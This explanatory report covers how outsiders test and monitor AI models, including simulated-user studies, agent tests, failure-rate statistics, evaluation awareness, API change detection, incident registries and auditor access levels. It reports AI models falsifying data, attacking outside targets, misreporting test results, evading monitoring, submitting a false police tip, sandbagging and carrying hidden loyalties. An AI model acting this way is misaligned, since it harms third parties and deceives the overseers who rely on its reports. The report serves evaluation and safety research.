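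Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for several developers. Companies listen to its reports, but they dispute how serious the findings are and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearing house that would grade reports on a common scale, alert every affected company and publish how long fixes take. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already meets some of their requests. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also report the same flaw to other companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

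### Testing behaviour in conversation

The simplest behavioural test is a script. The tester writes all the user's messages in advance, sends them to each model and scores the replies. This makes models easy to compare, but the script can't adapt to their replies. For example, if a model asks a distressed user whether they are safe, the user's next message is the same as it would have been without the question.

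In a simulated conversation, a second AI model plays the user. The tester gives it a character and a situation, and it replies to the tested model's messages. Another model, the grader, then reads the transcript and answers set questions about it. Since no person has to take part, testers can run thousands of long conversations.

Transluce ran more than 50,000 tests for a mental health study published in August 2026. It measured dozens of models on 14 behaviours, using simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To help make these users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or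 fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Many replies advised the user to seek support but also supplied the harmful material.

Using the companies' data probably made the test better but slightly less independent. Transluce couldn't check the patterns against the underlying conversations, so the simulation could also omit kinds of users that the companies' scans missed.

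A smaller study with human graders instead of AI reached a similar result. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, and tested six models. Trained clinicians scored every reply, according to GeekWire. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to direct prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Mpathic works for model developers, so it has an interest in the results, but it found the same weakness as Transluce, which makes the finding less likely to come from a quirk of AI grading.

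Most large tests go through the API, which may not show how released chatbots behave. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how far chatbots flatter users, escalate a conversation and reinforce delusions, and concluded that API tests are not enough to assess the chatbots people use. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, though newer models still showed substantial levels of these behaviours. Two conversations with nearly the same average score could develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average can hide a conversation that starts well and then deteriorates. In a repeat test of the same API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

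AI graders make mistakes, and their verdicts can depend on how the question is worded. For example, a reply that gives a crisis hotline and then writes the farewell note will pass if the grader is asked whether the model offered support, but fail if it is asked whether the model supplied the note. Mpathic's clinicians avoided this problem by recording helpful and harmful behaviour separately within each reply. A sensible way to check an AI grader is to have people score a sample of the same transcripts and see how often they agree with it.

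### Testing agents that use tools

What an agent does matters more than what it says, so testers need to give it an environment to act in. Using a real computer network is risky because the agent may attack outside targets, as several have done during security tests. AISI therefore used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate everything the agent interacts with. When the agent issues a command, another model writes the output that a real computer might return.

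AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test, which the institute ran shortly before Astra's release in September. Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI wanted to see whether the agent would attack outsiders to get the answer, such as by inserting malicious code into a software project that others rely on.

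When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Instructions that ruled out internet use more explicitly reduced this to 2 of 500 (0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 1.4%). Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). It attacked outsiders more often than the already public GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

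AISI had switched off the filters meant to block unauthorised hacking, so the rates reflect the model's own tendencies. People using the released product should see fewer completed attacks, but how many fewer depends on the filters, which this test didn't examine.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

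(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The three is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

Suppose a product has 300 million users who each have one conversation a day. The table shows how many failures there could be each day even if a test found none, assuming the test conversations were typical of real ones.

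| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 45,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 300 |

Even a study with 50,000 conversations has few for each model if it covers many models. Divided evenly among 25 models, 50,000 conversations give 2,000 per model. If a failure never appears in those 2,000, the upper bound on its rate is 0.15%. Separate results for three kinds of user would leave about 670 conversations per kind for each model, raising the bound to 0.45%.

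Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how easily a small sample can miss rare behaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. When Apollo explained in the prompt what harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The true rate under that prompt could still be as high as one in about 6,700.

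Testers need far fewer trials if they concentrate on situations where failures are likely. Suppose dangerous replies occur only in conversations with people in crisis, which make up one in 10,000 conversations. An overall failure rate of one in a million then means a rate of 1% among crisis conversations. About 300 trials of those conversations without a failure are enough to bound that rate, instead of three million trials across all conversations. This works only if testers know where failures happen, because testing crisis conversations won't detect a failure that occurs when someone asks for help with a tax form.

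Grading errors add to the problem. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, 300 clean trials support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.25%, instead of the 1% a perfect grader would give. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one good conversation in a thousand would flag about 3,000 in three million, and people would have to read every flagged conversation to find perhaps three real failures.

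### When the model recognises the test

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. That may be false if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Testers usually measure this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure rose to 50.6%. Because Astra made such remarks so often and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether its aims match what its developers intend).

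Evaluation awareness makes good results worthless only if the model recognises every test and always behaves better when it does. If it fails to recognise some tests, those trials still count. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of 300 trials with no failures. The other 150 put an upper bound of 2% on its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test, compared with 1% if all 300 counted. If it recognises 95% of them, only 15 trials count and the bound rises to 18%, which is nearly useless.

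Apollo's label-falsification results provide a check on the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, compared with Astra's 17 in 10,000. If Astra had the same underlying tendency as Sol and falsified labels in 36% of the runs it didn't recognise as tests, it would have to recognise more than 99.5% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 0.17%. That is about twice the highest rate at which it mentioned being tested in any of Apollo's environments. Recognition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, unless Astra nearly always recognised this test and usually didn't write that down.

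A model might recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In reasoning passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't notice one than it was for earlier models, though the result doesn't show that Astra hides its thoughts unprompted. The result also makes an earlier AISI finding less reassuring. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. Looking for recognition that a model never writes down requires access to its internal states.

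Awareness of being tested can also make bad results harder to interpret. In AISI's agent test, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked outsiders only when it was rightly convinced that they weren't real, the 12% figure would be weaker evidence of how it would act on the open internet. But in earlier incidents, models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking, so a model's belief that it is in a test doesn't make its actions safe.

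One response is to make tests harder for models to recognise, since artificial surroundings can reveal a surprising amount. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it. Better disguises may not work on the next model, so some testers start from real use instead.

OpenAI did this with 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had Astra produce a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, far below Apollo's figures. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work, although several different models had produced it. When an AI judge had to pick the real version from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of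 the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this exercise, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned being tested, the difference was 57%. If Astra were behaving better only because it detected the test more often, the gap should have shrunk. This is probably the best available evidence that evaluation awareness does not always explain good results, but it covers one company's staff and one kind of work, and OpenAI was testing its own model.

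Outside testers don't have those records, so they have to get realistic material in other ways. Transluce used patterns that companies supplied. AISI based RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, on how real users ask. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) got the material for DelusionEval directly from users. It contains 589 conversation histories, with 12,591 messages, from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The tested model receives a real message and the conversation that led up to it. Such a message gives the model fewer signs of a test than an invented one would, but 18 people who reported harm are not a representative sample of users. The earlier replies in each history also came from whichever chatbot the person was using, so the tested model has to continue a conversation that might not have gone so far if it had written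 those replies itself.

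## Monitoring released models: version changes, incidents and use

A test result describes a product only as it was when tested, because developers keep changing the model, filters, instructions and tools after release. Companies that host other developers' models can change them too, for instance by serving a compressed copy that costs less to run.

Some changes are accidents or sabotage. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). A safety test run a week earlier would not have detected these changes.

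Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine slow-changing things such as a company's governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automatically monitor fast-changing things such as API behaviour. Outsiders can already do some of this monitoring without a company's help.

### Detecting a change from outside

The simplest method is to send the same inputs on two dates and compare the answers. Suppose a model gave harmful answers to 2% of a tester's prompts in June, and the tester wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (the power). The number of answers needed on each date is

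n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, n is about 1,140 on each date, so the tester has to collect and grade about 2,280 answers in total. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 answers on each date, and detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 11,700.

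Frequent checks need a stricter threshold, because a tester who made this comparison every day at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

Checking whether a model has changed at all is much cheaper. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by measuring features of the model's text, such as how predictable the wording is, and testing whether the values from two dates plausibly come from the same distribution. Chauvin and colleagues need only one token of output, because some APIs also return the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. They send the letter "x", ask for one token and record these log probabilities.

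The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes many users' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic. The researchers therefore repeat the request on both dates, average the results for each token and calculate

S = (1/k) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here k is the number of different tokens observed, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the first and second dates. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, a computer repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups and recalculates S. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the original, the model or something around it has probably changed.

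Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Their method scored an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. Comparing scores on a set of algebra questions did so 87.8% of the time, and the two confidence intervals overlap. At GPT-4.1's prices, though, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with the new method and $332 with the algebra questions.

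Many services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 23% of endpoints (the addresses that serve a particular model) did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only output text. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change in the model then noticeably shifts how often each token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and its developers tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

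An alarm from any of these methods may have a harmless cause, such as new hardware, and the methods can also miss changes that matter for safety. A company could switch off a filter for questions about biological weapons without affecting a check that sends only the letter "x", because that prompt would not trigger the filter. Monitoring an API can miss changes that affect only a chat product, such as new instructions for Grok on X. A tester could reasonably run the cheap check every hour and repeat the full safety test after each alarm, but would also need to repeat the full test from time to time even if there were no alarms.

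### Silent changes and substituted models

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected undisclosed changes, spread across seven of the providers. They counted only large jumps, so they could have missed smaller changes. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes are spread evenly over time, a three-month study of one endpoint has about a one in five chance of overlapping with a change.

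Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The company serving a model can change how it runs the model even if the weights stay fixed. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one at xAI's 14. They couldn't confirm what had happened in any of the cases they asked about. xAI and another provider, Fireworks, did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. At least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text.

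A provider can also sell access to one model and serve another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that offer models such as GPT-5 to people who cannot easily buy access from the developer. It found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. An audit of three of them found widespread differences from the official APIs, including in safety behaviour, and evidence that some endpoints were not serving the model they advertised. A safety tester who uses such a service may publish results about the wrong model.

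Testing for substitution is hard because honest providers serve the same model in slightly different ways, so a test that flagged every difference would raise false alarms. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this variation. Its test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that sent 10% of its traffic to a different model.

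Dishonest providers can try to evade such tests by recognising benchmark questions and answering only those with the advertised model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counters this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But its test also needs a reference copy of the model that the tester can fully access, and only the developer has one for a closed model. An outsider can compare answers from Claude or GPT with the same model's past answers, but this will not reveal a substitution that was in place from the first day.

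### What incident reports can show

A product can fail in ways nobody tested even when monitoring detects no change in it. Incident reports are one way to find out about these failures. One such failure became public because an Australian user told a journalist about it. In August 2026, the user asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed and removed another person from a waitlist, which the user had not requested (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, citing Australia's ABC).

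For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 such records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged reports of the same event. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a supporting quotation.

Unlike a simple list of "AI incidents", the coding scheme records separately whether the agent acted, was itself the target, or produced something on which a person acted. It also records how the event became public and whether it caused real harm or only demonstrated that harm was possible. A coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, which counted as real harm. A demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data did not, because no customer was known to have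 lost data.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

These figures cover all 487 records, some of which involve self-driving vehicles and other systems that are not generative AI. The main analysis uses the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved real harm, and 34 of those 81 had no attacker.

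Many security tests would miss those 34. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. Every case involves an attacker, and the cases cover only three of the registry's twelve types of system. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a routine job. To test for such failures, evaluators need ordinary tasks that go wrong without an attacker, perhaps because the agent has too many permissions or a command fails halfway through.

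The 24% is the share of the registry's 336 records that involve real harm. It doesn't measure the chance that an agent causes harm, because nobody knows how many times the systems in the registry were used. It also isn't a measure of the share of all failures that cause harm, because it depends heavily on who publishes. A single security research site supplied 75 of the records, none with real harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

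Comparisons between kinds of agent have the same problem. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants. Most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before anyone was hurt, so this gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Among attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, real harm occurred in 30 of 33 records for fully autonomous systems and 6 of 7 for assistants.

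The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could affect which events they collect and how they classify them. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people working independently would agree. The registry is still useful for finding kinds of failure to test, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen.

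### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents that almost no outsider could have noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal.

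In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercially available model, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip written as if by a possible witness. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page did not describe a suspect.

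Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026)), and notified the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their system had marked the tip as spam, and they found it only after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. Even if an officer had read it, they would probably have taken it for a vague message from a member of the public.

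An outside tester with only an API account could have discovered the tendency without knowing about the event, by building a simulated tip page, giving Haiku 4.5 similar instructions and counting how often it submitted something false. The hard part would have been thinking of that test among thousands of others. Now that the case is public, testers can easily add this test.

Outsiders' chances of noticing the other incidents varied. The server's operator might have found the commands in its own records, but would not necessarily have known that an AI sent them. Anthropic's logs of its web tool would have shown the use of link shorteners most clearly. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't ask them whether the impact really was minimal. In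 the Philadelphia case, the police statement independently confirms the main facts.

Anthropic had already searched its records for models that had reached the open internet during security tests, on a scale no outsider could match. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company found four. One uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models had internet access because of a misconfiguration, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems plausible, but checking it would require Anthropic's records of ordinary use.

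### Conversations from real use

Outsiders can study real conversations if users donate or publish them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from work at Transluce, Zhang's own organisation. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

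Unlike the incident registry, this study can give a rate, because the total number of sessions is known. With 8,600 sessions, the margin of error from chance is about 0.3 percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether the sessions are typical, because programmers who publish their work may use agents differently from a bank's staff. Donated chats are even more selective when researchers recruit people because something went wrong, as with the 18 people who donated chats for DelusionEval.

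Developers have far more data, and in 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study some of it. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude read each conversation and answered the researchers' questions about it, and the researchers never saw the conversations themselves. Software then grouped the answers and discarded any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that would help people break its rules, but the researchers were free to publish unflattering findings. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people were delegating tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

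These protections make errors hard to find because nobody can read the original conversations. If a question is badly worded, Claude may put conversations in the wrong category. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a question asking for a problem in every conversation will produce one every time, however trivial. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. The researchers could practise on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but its chats are more casual, and some questions that worked on them failed on Claude's data.

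The pilot was also poorly suited to finding rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and the software could discard a group that small. Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, which safeguard testers would particularly want. This affected between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study. The sample excluded business and API customers, so it left out many of the agents that companies build on Claude.

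Much of this caution is justified, because someone might recognise a person from an unusual combination of details even without a name. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to respond by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a group, which will protect people better but also hide more of the rare cases.

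Some questions about tests can be answered only with a developer's records. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests examined how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false account of the test's purpose made them worse. A model that thinks a test rewards persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use. An outside tester would see only the poor result and could not tell that the model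 behaved better outside the test.

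## Controlled experiments on what deeper access adds

A tester with an ordinary account often can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. Deeper access might settle the question, but companies are reluctant to give it because of the risk of leaks. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much the extra access helps. In most of their experiments, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group, with a set level of access, tries to find it.

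### Kinds and levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

The simplest improvements on an ordinary account are still forms of black-box access. The company can show testers the model's raw chain of thought, which helps them tell whether the model lacks an answer or is withholding it. It can also supply a helpful-only version or let testers switch off the filters.

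Grey-box access adds output probabilities, which can save many requests. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, estimating that rate to within three percentage points by asking repeatedly would take about 900 requests. When the answer is a single token, one request that returns probabilities gives the rate directly. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length first, because the reasoning differs each time. Grey-box testers may also be able to fine-tune the model on their own examples, to see whether a little training brings out abilities that prompts don't.

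White-box access adds the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Testers can train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether, for example, the model is lying. They can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, and use them to search for weaknesses systematically instead of guessing at prompts.

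Information about a model makes its test results easier to interpret. A tester who has read the system prompt can tell whether the model failed a question because of an instruction. Testers who know which dangerous subjects were in the training data have a better idea of where to look, and they can compare their scores with the company's own to see whether theirs are surprisingly low. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

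| Level | Access to the model | Information | Releases it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning and control over filters | System prompt, available tools, subjects in the training data, safeguards and their performance | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Tool settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | A significant jump in capability |
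| AL3 | White-box, with activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, especially if the release decision depends on the results |

The paper matches these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three levels allow at least 20 working days. Even AL1 gives testers much more access than customers get, so most tests of released products described so far fall below it. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now.

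Matching access to the size of a jump in capability is difficult partly because testers may need deeper access to measure the jump. If a model hides an ability, or testers fail to elicit it, a large jump could look like a minor update.

### Fine-tuning and suppressed abilities

The best evidence for deeper access concerns fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a small open-weight Llama model from Meta. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose chosen knowledge, and tested 65 versions of the model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 techniques, five of which changed only the input and six of which altered the model's weights or activations.

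The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, its score fell to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best attack that altered the model raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Some of the input attacks used gradients to find their prompts, so a tester with only black-box access would probably have done worse.

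Fine-tuning probably mostly revealed biology knowledge the model still had, rather than teaching it the subject again, because it involved so little training. The researchers never used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

For a closed product, fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what future attackers might achieve with prompts alone, but not a strict upper limit. Fine-tuning matched or beat AISI's own unpublished attacks on 60 of the 65 model versions, but the attacks did better on the other five. All 65 versions came from one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

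AISI has also studied whether testers can recognise a model that deliberately underperforms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a cue known only to the red team. The other three did not sandbag, but two of those had odd behaviours meant to attract suspicion.

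The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It first worked for 160 person-hours, reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also fine-tune the models on a few correct examples. Its answers counted as correct if it was at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that an honest one was.

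| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

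The team got one model right before fine-tuning and two afterwards, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, the team even recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. Yew was a small, ordinary model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team expected a model of that size to do better, so it found Yew's mistakes suspicious.

Fine-tuning worked better than these totals suggest. Training Cedar on one correct example fully restored its performance on the task. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks and became less confident about Oak. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

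But fine-tuning sometimes improves honest models too. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and this helped convince the team that it was sandbagging. Such gains are a serious problem for a tester who wants to prove that a model hid something, but they matter much less to a tester who wants to know the most the model can do, since the higher score measures that whatever the reason for the lower score.

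The contest had only one blue team, which had spent 160 hours on the models before it could fine-tune them, so some of its later progress may have come from the extra time. Taylor and colleagues caution that models like theirs, which underperform until they receive a cue, may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags to protect its own goals.

### Searching for hidden aims

Finding an unwanted aim is harder than measuring a suspected ability, because the tester may not know what to look for. In a 2025 contest organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams searched a model for a hidden tendency to reward hack, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The team with only API access failed, while a team with the weights and training data succeeded (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

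This contest can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, though people often cite it as evidence for white-box access. Only one team was limited to the API, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the tester, which made a larger comparison possible. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, then trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

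With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue, outside the usual conversation format. This method is black-box, meaning it doesn't look inside the model, but chat products rarely let users send raw text this way. Some useful extra access may therefore consist only of more control over the input.

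Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models whose behaviours were easiest to find, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The models' answers then often included false confessions, which the agent followed, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

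The agent was part of the problem, because it sometimes failed to understand useful evidence it already had. A stronger agent or a skilled person might use internal tools better. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these tools add for an inexpert tester than of the most that white-box access could achieve.

Information can matter more than access to the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour one politician, but only with certain users. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Five black-box techniques found nothing unless the tester knew the politician's name. Knowing which users triggered the behaviour was not enough. With the name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, so one that found nothing could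 still have a true detection rate of up to about 10%.

Trying every possible name would take 100,000 conversations if a tester had 100 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible triggers and ran 20 conversations for each combination.

The secret loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger used an AI monitor to rate random samples of 100 training conversations. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, meaning it taught the loyalty, five of the seven the monitor rated most worrying were poisoned. When about 3% were poisoned, one of the top three was. This is promising because finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. The result would be harder to repeat on a real model, whose training data might contain a few hundred harmful documents among billions, because a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss them.

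### What carries over to real products

These experiments used small or open-weight models, and their creators knew what was hidden in the models. The results may not apply to natural behaviours, because planted ones can be easier or harder to find. Charnock and colleagues found no public case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model.

Behaviours planted by deliberate training may be easier to find than those that emerge during ordinary training. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its internal workings, whereas a tendency that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. *AuditBench* lists this as a limitation of its own models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), training had biased one model's activations towards the secret word it was trained to hide, which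 made white-box tools unrealistically effective.

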